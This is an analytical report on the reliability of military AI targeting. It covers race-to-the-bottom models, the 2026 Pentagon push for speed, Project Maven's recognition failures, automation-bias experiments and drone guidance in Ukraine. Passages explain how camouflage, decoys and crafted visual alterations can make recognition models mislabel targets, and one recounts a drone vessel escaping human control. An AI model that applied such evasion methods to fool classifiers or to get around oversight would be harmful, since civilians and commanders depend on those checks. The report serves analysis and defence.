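Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. Their players are two states competing to develop a powerful military technology. The choices and payoffs are otherwise nearly the same, but luck now plays a part. If the states' capabilities minus their safety levels are *k*₁ and *k*₂ (unrelated to the error cost in the game above), the first state wins with probability

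e^(*m k*₁) / (e^(*m k*₁) + e^(*m k*₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, and *m* measures how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead brings victory. A state with an advantage of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, about 77 per cent if *m* is 6, and 98 per cent if *m* is 20.

Risk generally rises with *m*. When *m* is low, luck settles most of the outcome, so a state gains little by cutting corners and tests its weapons. This helps explain why Altmann and Sauer disagree with Jon Lindsay, who argued in the previous section that poor data and unclear judgments keep AI from deciding wars. If he is right, *m* is low and states have little reason to rush. Altmann and Sauer expect faster machines to have a decisive edge, which implies a high *m*.

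Information about a rival can raise or lower risk. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one has little chance of winning, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. In one simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect dominates when *m* is above about 6, making public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge. Below that point, public knowledge is safer. A later section considers how close the actual rivals are, but closeness alone does not determine how dangerous a race is.

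In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 version of the Stafford model in which a larger gap increases the risk when the rivals are very hostile. A state that is far behind may then be desperate enough to use the technology despite the danger.

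In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. An extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues fits weapons better, because in practice both states test and field dangerous systems. In this extension the loser's precautions also affect the risk, and both states become less careful, because each is slowed by all of its own precautions while the overall risk depends only partly on them.

The historical cases illustrate the model but do not test it. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This supports the claim that a mistaken belief can drive a race. But the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965.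 Most of the build-up therefore came after it had corrected the mistake, and something other than fear of being behind must have sustained it.

### What the models leave out

In both models, each gain in safety requires an equal loss of performance. That suits a laboratory deciding whether to stop and check for a catastrophe, but it fits target identification poorly. A drone that mistakes tractors for tanks is less safe and also a worse weapon, and testing can improve both its safety and its performance. The trade-off is between fielding a weapon sooner and fielding a better one, and it varies by weapon. Six months of testing would remove most of the value of a guided drone that will be obsolete in three months, but would take up little of the service life of a warship's air defence, which has to work for decades.

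Both models also assume an unusual kind of race, with a single finishing line and a large advantage for the winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the fear of a race to the bottom to AI far more capable than people, which might give one state lasting dominance. A better system for identifying tanks would not give a state a comparable advantage. States field weapons, watch them fail, fix them and field them again, so one early release need not decide the competition. Through this repetition, states may also learn that a rival is more or less reckless than they feared.

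Both models assume that a disaster hurts every state equally, including the one that caused it. Even so, the racers cut safety when enmity is high and the race is close. Targeting errors usually harm particular people, many of them civilians in another country. A state whose errors mostly harm others has even less reason to be careful than the models assume, while a state whose errors mainly kill its own troops has more.

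In the model, each state is also a single, well-informed decision-maker. The players know how decisive the race is and how capabilities are distributed. When none of them knows its own capability, they respond with caution, though real officials may respond with optimism. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that hype can make a race more dangerous by persuading governments that quick progress is certain. Their model also leaves out companies that profit from early orders and generals who can refuse a weapon. It doesn't let states make agreements, which a later section considers.

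Finally, both models leave out the harm from delay when both sides wait. In the game above, two states that test fully each get 3, the best shared outcome. This makes sense for rivals at peace, who lose little if both get a new drone a year late. An army already at war may lose soldiers every week it goes without the drone, whatever its enemy does, so fielding it early can be the better choice even without a race.

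## The case that falling behind is the greater risk

Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, accepts that military AI will have faults but thinks that adopting it late would do more harm. He wants his officials to weigh risks in peacetime the way an army at war does. His main statement of this view is a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It applies to the whole department, which is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

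### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth expects AI to redefine warfare over the next decade and calls the change a race, at one point an "AI arms race". He concludes that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He repeated the argument three days later in a speech at SpaceX (Department of War, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*). He said America's advantages in entrepreneurs, capital markets and combat data would not matter if bureaucracy suffocated them.

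Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend, though Hegseth does not define the word. A vision model that labels a tractor as a tank is inaccurate rather than misaligned. His best-known sentence therefore reveals little about how he regards errors in target identification, but his instructions on speed and testing reveal more.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office must measure how quickly seven priority projects deploy their software and report the results every month. One project, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support. These agents are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Companies must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, which Hegseth makes a primary criterion for buying models. This rule concerns large commercial models, so it affects decision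 support more than the small vision models in drones. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

*The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, by Abou-Elias and Hartung of the Quincy Institute, objects that this measures success by the rate of adoption and ignores reliability and performance. The objection is a little unfair, since Hegseth also wants to know how much people use each system and what it contributes to missions. But a widely used system can still pick the wrong targets, and he doesn't ask anyone to count errors.

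His position on testing is ambiguous. He wants officials to eliminate "blockers" to, among other things, "test and evaluation and certification". That could mean removing obstacles to testing, such as a shortage of test ranges, or treating the tests themselves as obstacles. The sentence continues with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading. In his speech he said the department now treated barriers in these areas as "operational risks". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute, so it could shorten a trial required only by Pentagon policy.

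In June President Trump issued a similar policy, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It orders them to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to test AI rigorously for reliability. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, think removing barriers was overdue, but point out that Trump neither made one office responsible for reliability nor directed funding for the work. He did give defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods.

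### Why officials fear delay

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said "we were caught flat-footed" by drone warfare in Ukraine, and that the Ukrainians "invented what they actually needed because we didn't have it" (Hindustan Times, *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of such weapons, and that its organisers want it running by October 2027.

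The example is good evidence that a military can miss an important weapon, but weaker evidence that it should test less. Michael explained that "we just didn't imagine it", and he did not blame testers for delaying the drones.

Paul Scharre concluded from the Pentagon's slow adoption of AI that a short lead in the laboratory makes no difference on the battlefield. People who fear delay conclude from the same slow adoption that the military that adopts AI faster will win. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* quotes Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works in cybersecurity. He argues that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them sooner, connects them to command systems and is willing to use them. But only tests or combat records can show whether a targeting model is good enough.

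The fear of falling behind also exists outside the United States. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and China's 2019 defence white paper warned of technological surprise and a widening technology gap. Neither statement goes as far as Hegseth's, because neither compares the danger of delay with the danger of faulty weapons. Ukraine's government has the most immediate reason to make that comparison, since its soldiers may die while a useful weapon is still in trials.

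Trump adds that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If he is right, American caution could give them an advantage. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Chief Digital and AI Office, made a similar argument in September 2026, acknowledging that the technology carries risks but rejecting calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

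Trump offers no evidence of how rivals supervise their weapons, and some evidence suggests that at least one rival, China, favours human supervision. Scharre found that Chinese officers were keen to keep people supervising AI. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that in November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans.

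In the game in the previous section, a state that suffers enough from its own errors does better by testing, even if its rival fields AI early. Hegseth's argument fits the version in which a fast war leaves a state that fields AI late no time to recover, though even there testing would be better if errors did enough damage.

### Learning from use

Speaking at SpaceX, Hegseth complained that the Pentagon had not accepted failure: "we never fail, which means we never learn". He wants to give AI to operators, gather their feedback "within days not years", and send out updates faster than the enemy can adapt.

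The argument that falling behind is the greater risk is serious because trial results become less useful as the enemy adapts. Suppose an enemy covers its tanks with a new kind of netting on Monday, and a drone model that used to find nine in ten of them now finds four in ten. A unit that reports the misses with pictures on Tuesday might have a corrected model by the weekend. Engineers at a test range at home would not know about the netting until someone at the front told them.

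Armed forces can do some of this learning in exercises, where mistakes do less harm. The Pentagon selected 25 companies for Crucible 2, a five-day event in Florida in June 2026 where they would try out autonomous systems with military operators (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). Such an event also tests the systems, but a summer test in Florida cannot show how well a drone identifies tanks in snow.

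Learning from combat depends on somebody noticing the errors, and the jamming that makes onboard autonomy attractive also makes its errors harder to notice. If jamming cuts a drone's link before its final approach, the operator doesn't see what it hits, and the explosion usually destroys the drone's own recording. Unless another drone films the strike, the unit may log a burning decoy as a tank. Engineers who train the next model on that log will teach it to identify decoys as tanks.

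The rarer an error is, the longer it takes to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system picks a wrong target less than once in 100 attacks, an army needs about 300 attacks in similar conditions, all checked and found correct. To show an error rate below one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000. If the army gets a new model every month, it has to start much of that count again.

An army also needs staff to do the checking. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That same month, an American strike hit a girls' school in Iran that the United States had mistaken for a military target, killing more than 100 people.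 The planners had used an AI targeting system, but the government has not released the findings of its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software contributed to the mistake or whether anyone has corrected it.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that haste can even slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has mapped its failures, and then work around it. They also write that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the priority projects. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, reports that the Pentagon announced Agent Network in late June and promised rigorous testing. Both accounts may be correct, since Hegseth had asked for demonstrations by the system's users rather than an announcement.

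### Jamming, short warning times and human error

The case for speed also depends on how well drones would work without AI. Where jamming makes radio-piloted drones useless, a guidance model that hits the chosen tank three times in ten is an improvement, even if a pilot with a clear link would hit it seven times in ten. This is a good argument for terminal guidance towards a target that a person has chosen. It is a weaker argument for drones that choose their own targets, because jamming doesn't make their choices any more accurate. Armies can also get around jamming without onboard autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, although the cable limits their range.

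Sometimes a human operator would be too slow even with a perfect communications link. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Michael told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". One of his examples was an interceptor in space that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys. Such a weapon probably has to be autonomous. But a rocket carrying a satellite can resemble a missile during those 90 seconds, and shooting down such a rocket could provoke a crisis with a nuclear power.

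People also misidentify targets, especially when they are tired or frightened. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's combat system correctly recorded it climbing. Software does not panic, so it might avoid some such mistakes. Trump writes, more hopefully, that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians".

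To test that claim, an army would need to compare the error rates of people and software under the same conditions and count how many decisions each makes. Suppose a tired analyst wrongly approves attacks on 5 of every 100 farm vehicles he reviews, and software does so for only 3. If the software reviews 1,000 farm vehicles in the time the analyst takes to review 100, it approves 30 wrong attacks to his 5. A software fault can also recur in every drone that runs it, whereas a gunner's panic affects only his own gun. And fatigue can still affect the decision if a tired officer has to approve the software's recommendations.

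### Estimating both risks

Hegseth asserts that falling behind is the greater risk, but he doesn't estimate either risk. A rough estimate would not be hard to set up. To use invented figures, suppose a six-month trial would remove most of a drone's faults. If war broke out during those months, fighting without the drone would cause 5,000 extra deaths, and fighting with the untested version would cause 1,000. Fielding it untested would also cause 10 accidental deaths whether or not there was a war.

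If the chance of war in those six months is 2 per cent, waiting leads to 100 deaths on average (0.02 × 5,000) and early fielding leads to 30 (10 + 0.02 × 1,000), so the army should field the drone. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, waiting leads to 5 deaths and early fielding to 11, so the army should finish the trial. The average number of deaths is the same for both choices when the chance of war is 0.25 per cent.

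Hegseth tells officials to approach such trade-offs "as if we were at war". In this example, that means setting the chance of war at 100 per cent, which makes early fielding the better choice by a wide margin. He could defend this approach by pointing out that the United States was bombing Iran by February, though Iran is not the rival he thinks the country is racing. He could also argue that a weapon already in service may deter an attack, but it can do so only if the enemy believes it works.

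His rule also covers very different uses of AI. The Pentagon uses AI both to speed up contracting and to find targets, and a mistake in a draft contract is much easier to correct than a strike on the wrong building. Some senior officials draw this distinction. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force, according to National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*. Michael worries about delay, but he also wants "appropriate human judgment at every level". The case for speed is most convincing where errors do little harm and somebody will notice them.

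### Five questions that divide the views

Those who expect restraint, those who fear a race to the bottom and those who fear delay disagree on five questions:

1. How well do the systems work? Frequent, visible failures would favour restraint. Failures that armies overlook would make a race to the bottom more dangerous, and quick improvement in use would support Hegseth.
2. How do governments behave? They may hold back weapons they distrust, cut tests because they fear a rival, or field weapons early and then correct the faults.
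3. Do errors escalate? If one misidentified target can start or widen a war, early fielding costs far more than a count of accidents suggests.
4. How close are the rivals? A state with a long lead has time to test, while one that is level with its rival or behind has more reason to fear delay.
5. Can agreements hold? If they can, rivals could slow down together, and caution would no longer mean "unilateral disarmament".

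## How well machines identify targets in tests

In early 2024 Bloomberg published a comparison, relayed by the Kyiv Independent, between soldiers and the software of Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort since 2017 to find military objects in drone and satellite images. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while the software did so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. These figures are more than two years old and don't show how well the best current models perform, but the causes of the drop in snow still apply.

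### How a model arrives at a label

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers that give the brightness or colour of each pixel. A typical recognition model passes small filters over this grid. Each filter multiplies neighbouring pixels by a set of weights and adds the results, and the sum is high wherever the picture contains a certain pattern, such as a straight edge. Later layers of filters combine edges into larger shapes, for example a long barrel above a row of wheels. The last layer produces one raw score for each label on the model's list.

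Engineers train the model by giving it a labelled picture, measuring how far its scores are from the right answer, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with thousands of pictures. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, says that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

A formula called softmax commonly turns the raw scores into confidence scores that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a model can label a picture only as a tank, truck or tractor, and gives those labels raw scores of 4, 2 and 0.5. The three powers are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1.6, so the confidence for "tank" is 54.6 divided by 63.6, or 0.86.

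The same kind of model can process data from infrared cameras or radar, but the two sensors measure different things. An infrared camera records heat. A tank that has just been driving stands out because its engine is hot, but one that has been parked all night may be barely warmer than the ground. A radar sends out radio pulses and measures the strength and delay of the echoes. An aircraft can combine echoes from many points along its path into an image, in which metal corners look bright and surfaces that reflect the pulse away from the aircraft look dark. Radar works at night and through cloud, but if the tank turns by a few degrees, different corners reflect the pulse back and the bright spots move, so the model needs examples from many angles.

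### Season, terrain and sensor angle

A model learns whatever patterns separate the labels in its training pictures, and these may have little to do with the features that define a tank. If most of the tanks in those pictures stood on sand, the model may give a higher "tank" score to a dark shape on a pale background and a lower score to the same tank in front of trees.

This is probably part of what happened to Maven. Manson told The Wire China that its algorithms became good enough in desert conditions but dropped to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. The review of her book gives their earlier success rate in Afghanistan as 70 per cent. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow or to tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, and detection scores fell to between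 10 and 30 per cent. The scores started to recover after the Americans collected new satellite images and had the algorithms retrained.

The recovery shows that engineers can fix this kind of failure, but they need pictures of the enemy's equipment where the war is being fought. Manson said the retraining took time, and that algorithms suited to the terrain and the enemy's weapons are "mission-critical" in a war's opening days. A state that counts on AI for a quick victory therefore has to collect those pictures in peacetime.

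Changing the viewing angle can reduce accuracy as much as changing the scenery. In 2021 the US Air Force described a trial of an experimental target recognition program that, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, had worked well in perfect conditions. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that developers had trained the program to detect a single missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly overhead. It was right only about 25 per cent of the time. Because the angle and the number of missiles both changed, the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the errors.

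### Overconfident scores and unknown objects

Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the Air Force trial, was not surprised by the program's low accuracy. He was more concerned that its confidence score was 90 per cent. "It was confidently wrong," he said, according to Military Times. At that score, a well-calibrated program would have been right about 90 times in 100, rather than 25.

The softmax formula shows one way this can happen, because it compares the labels only with each other. If every raw score in the example above were 4 lower, the scores would be 0, −2 and −3.5, and the confidence for "tank" would still be 0.86, even though the picture would match all three patterns much less well. Given a picture of a combine harvester, which is not on its list, the model still has to divide its confidence among tank, truck and tractor, and "tank" may receive most of it.

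Engineers have partial remedies. They can add a "none of these" label, but they must train it on examples of other things, and nobody has a complete collection of everything a drone might see. They can set aside pictures whose raw scores are all low. They can also rescale the confidence scores to match how often the model is right on a set of check pictures, though a rescaling based on summer pictures may be wrong in winter.

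A commander who relies on these confidence scores can therefore misjudge when to be careful. An army might order its drones to attack only when the confidence is above 0.95, which would reduce false alarms in familiar conditions but cause the drones to miss more tanks. Such a rule might prevent very few mistakes in the conditions of the Air Force trial.

### Scarce pictures of enemy equipment

Armies hide their newest weapons, so there are far fewer photographs for training software to recognise them than the millions available for recognising cats. The photographs that do exist are often taken from the ground at parades, where the vehicles are clean. A drone sees the same vehicles from above, dirty and under netting. Engineers can fill some of the gaps with computer-generated images, but these rely on guesses about what the real weapons look like.

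Even an army's own recordings may be of little use. Manson found that Maven's developers had access to several years of old drone video but couldn't integrate it with their systems. They first asked volunteers from the armed services to label images. The volunteers were inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images. A wrong label does more harm than a missing one, because training on it pushes the model's weights in the wrong direction. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

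In 2023 the United States began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels. By the summer of 2025 the developers could show General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an algorithm that recognised a Chinese destroyer. But in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that the algorithm worked only "sometimes", and that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the Pentagon is developing. Some of her reasons were organisational, such as suppliers delivering algorithms late and engineers struggling to fit them to many kinds of drone. She also gave physical reasons, telling The Wire China that a drop of sea spray can interrupt the tracking on a boat with a single camera.

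This journalist's account gives no error rates, so it does not show how much the models have improved since 2024. It does suggest that a large, well-funded collection effort had not solved the problem for drones by early 2026, even at sea, where the background is simpler than in a town.

### Camouflage, decoys and misleading inputs

All the failures so far can happen without any effort by an enemy, but an enemy can make them more likely with camouflage and decoys. Netting breaks up a tank's outline and lowers the chance that the model detects it, while a decoy raises the number of false alarms. An inflatable tank with a heater inside may fool daylight and infrared cameras, but to fool radar it also needs something that reflects like metal. Combining several sensors therefore makes deception harder, though not impossible.

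An enemy can also alter an object's appearance to make a particular kind of model mislabel it. Models rely partly on patterns that people would ignore, so an alteration that looks meaningless to a soldier can change the label. Distance, lighting and a moving camera often weaken the effect outside a laboratory. Developers can train a model on altered pictures to make it more resistant, but this mainly protects it against the kinds of alteration they thought of.

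### Rare targets and false alarms

Accuracy figures are easy to misread when most of the objects in view are harmless. Suppose a drone photographs 1,000 vehicles on the roads behind a front line, and 10 of them are military. Its software detects 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. On average, it raises 9.5 correct alarms (0.95 × 10) and 49.5 false ones (0.05 × 990). Only 16 per cent of the vehicles it flags are military, a share known as the positive predictive value.

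If fog or snow cuts detection to 70 per cent and doubles the false alarm rate to 10 per cent, the software raises 7 correct alarms and 99 false ones in a group of 10 targets and 990 civilian vehicles. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, falls below 7 per cent. To raise that share to 90 per cent at the original detection rate, the software could flag only about one civilian vehicle in 940.

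Maven's early record fits this pattern. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of its detections were wrong when special operations troops first used it. The software still helped them during one raid, when it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Checking several false alarms can be worth an analyst's time for one such find, but a weapon that attacks whatever it flags would also attack on every false alarm.

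The same software does much better where nearly everything is a target. Manson said that people expect the armed forces to accept more risk in a war over the Pacific than in a city. On this argument, once civilian ships have had time to leave a section of the sea, an algorithm only needs to detect that something is there, not identify the ship. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 vessels left in the area belong to the enemy. With the same error rates as before, the software would raise 855 correct alarms and 5 false ones.

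| Situation | Real targets per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, good conditions | 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Roads, poor conditions | 10 | 7 | 99 | 6.6% |
| Closed area of sea | 900 | 855 | 5 | 99.4% |

The argument holds only if the civilian ships have left, and Manson added that commanders would have to be very careful about their own vessels. It also shows how a state could use mediocre recognition software by choosing where to fight. Doubts about reliability may therefore slow the use of autonomous weapons in towns much more than at sea.

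### What tests of people and software compare

The figures of 84 and 60 per cent measure how often people and software, respectively, identified a tank correctly. Converting them to positive predictive values would require the false alarm rates and the share of tanks among the objects examined. The figures also don't measure speed. Algorithms can exceed people at identifying objects at scale, though not necessarily in accuracy, according to a January paper from the Modern War Institute (2026). Software that finds 60 per cent of tanks but searches ten times as much ground will find about seven times as many tanks as soldiers who find 84 per cent, but its false alarms will also increase with the ground it covers.

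Manson reports that Maven's developers found it hard to tell whether their algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because they had no baseline for human performance. They also thought the comparison was unfair, because they wanted the software to search areas too large for any analyst and a person to check what it found.

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps tested this combination in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a test in the summer of 2020 in which a program scanned satellite images and flagged a decommissioned tank as a possible target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Such an exercise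 shows that the steps work together, but it reveals little about how well the software would find a hidden tank, because the testers put this one out themselves and it was stationary.

Tests of complete weapons can also expose faults unrelated to recognition. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, recounts a recent US Navy trial in which a drone vessel escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat. The Coast Guard rescued the captain. Hehir, who argues for binding rules on autonomous weapons, uses the accident to show how quickly a loss of control can do harm. The accident is not evidence of how well the vessel identified targets, since a vessel with a perfect recognition model could have had the same accident.

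### How many errors people catch

Armed forces often count on a person to catch the software's mistakes. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on how people respond to advice from software, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aircraft that had some of its features obscured.

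In most rounds, participants received advice after their first answer, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, those with a modest background in AI were the most likely to switch, at about 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

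Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could verify the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9 per cent. These percentages are of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the chance of switching, as estimated by a statistical model, was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

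The cadets would not necessarily have caught more than 90 per cent of the AI's errors, because some of them had already given the wrong answer themselves and the wrong advice merely confirmed it. In practice the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally good, 23 of every 100 would have been wrong at the start and about 8 more would have become wrong after bad advice, so about 31 of every 100 wrong recommendations would have been accepted. At that rate, about 15 of the 49.5 false alarms in the road example would remain. Even if the reviewers approved every real target, the positive predictive value would rise only from 16 to about 38 per cent. Trained analysts with more than ten seconds should do better than this rough estimate.

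Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The counts make this conclusion doubtful. For the cadets, the paper counts 229 rejections in 516 trials, but 516 is roughly the number of all their easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in about half of those. If all 229 were real rejections, cadets turned down correct advice almost nine times in ten. The figure probably includes many people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the advice.

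The finding that cadets resist wrong advice better than the public is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain it, but say they cannot prove this. The public sample scored 52 per cent during practice, hardly better than guessing, although the difference between the groups remained when the researchers controlled for practice scores. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

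The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, in 8.5 per cent of cases against 4.6 per cent. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as sensible trust. But chance decided whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more reliable. An officer who learns that a model passed extensive tests might trust it in the same way, even if it was tested only in a desert and would be used elsewhere.

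Soldiers can also be too sceptical. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of the study "Black Box Warfare", in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. They tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained its recommendations reduced this distrust. If distrust slows adoption, that supports the view that unreliability restrains armed forces. A distrustful commander may also reject the software when a correct warning about civilians would matter most.

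An officer may have to judge far more recommendations in practice than in an experiment. Kraus quotes one who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That may have been reasonable if the software was right each time. But Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that found people make more errors of this kind when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Users of a better model may therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes, even though it makes fewer.

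### Why learning systems are harder to certify

Most recognition models have weights that stay fixed after training, so an army uses the same model that testers measured, though perhaps in different conditions. Its accuracy may still fall as the enemy adapts, a problem that engineers call drift. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that operators may be unable to detect drift in systems that advise commanders. They also warn that current certification procedures, which suit conventional weapons, offer few measures or standards for AI.

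A system that keeps learning after deployment is harder to test. Ayeza Areej argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that such a system's certification becomes less meaningful as the system changes. If a drone passes its trials and then adjusts its weights after flying over snow, the test results describe the earlier model. The adjustment may improve recognition in snow and worsen it in forest, because the same weights serve both. If 100 drones each learn from what they see, the army soon has 100 different models.

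Areej points out that an enemy can also use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what a system observes and create weaknesses in how it adapts.

One way round this is to let weapons collect data but not change themselves. Engineers would retrain the model at a base, test it on stored pictures and send it out only if it did no worse than before on any task. This takes far less time than a field trial, and it would suit Pete Hegseth's wish for updates faster than the enemy can adapt. But stored pictures show only conditions already recorded, so the new model could pass despite a fault that appears only against new equipment. Areej notes that the autonomous drones reported in Ukraine in 2026 were not adapting to battlefield data, so certifying weapons that change themselves is mostly a future problem.

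### What tests cannot show about an enemy who adapts

A test result is an average over conditions the testers chose, but an enemy looks for the conditions in which the weapon does worst. If a model detects 95 per cent of tanks in nine combinations of terrain and disguise and 20 per cent in a tenth, its average in a trial that weights all ten equally is 87.5 per cent. An enemy that discovers this weakness can use the tenth combination for all its tanks, and the weapon will then detect only one in five.

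Testers can reduce the risk that a weapon fails unexpectedly in war by using a red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to defeat the weapon. If the team finds a condition in which the weapon fails, engineers have a chance to fix it beforehand. Finding nothing doesn't prove that the weapon has no such weakness, because the team may have lacked the time or imagination to find it. The team also has to guess what the enemy can build and how much the enemy knows about the weapon.

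After the first attacks, the enemy may recover a drone that crashed without exploding. They would then have its camera, its computer and perhaps its recognition model, and could test disguises on it in private until one worked. They can also make their military trucks look more like civilian ones. The attacker must then either miss more targets or lower the threshold for identifying a truck as military and hit more civilian trucks. Trials held before the disguise appeared would not have measured either increase.

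## How AI targeting has performed in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

In combat, targeting software faces an enemy who adapts. Its results are also harder to measure than on a test range, because no independent observer counts the hits and misses. Most of what outsiders know comes from armies, manufacturers and officials who speak anonymously to journalists. AI was also used differently in each war. In Ukraine it mainly steers drones, in Gaza it recommended people and buildings to attack, and in Iran it helped American staff draw up a long list of targets quickly.

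### Ukraine: what terminal guidance changed

The pilot of a typical small attack drone in Ukraine steers by live video sent over radio. Jamming is most disruptive near the end of the flight, when the drone is nearing any jammer that protects the target and has dropped low enough for hills and buildings to block the signal. Terminal guidance software steers the drone through this stretch. The pilot marks the target while the picture is still clear, and the software finds the marked patch in each new frame and steers towards it, a technique called pixel lock. The software can do this without identifying what the patch shows, so it also makes the drone more likely to hit a tractor that the pilot marked by mistake.

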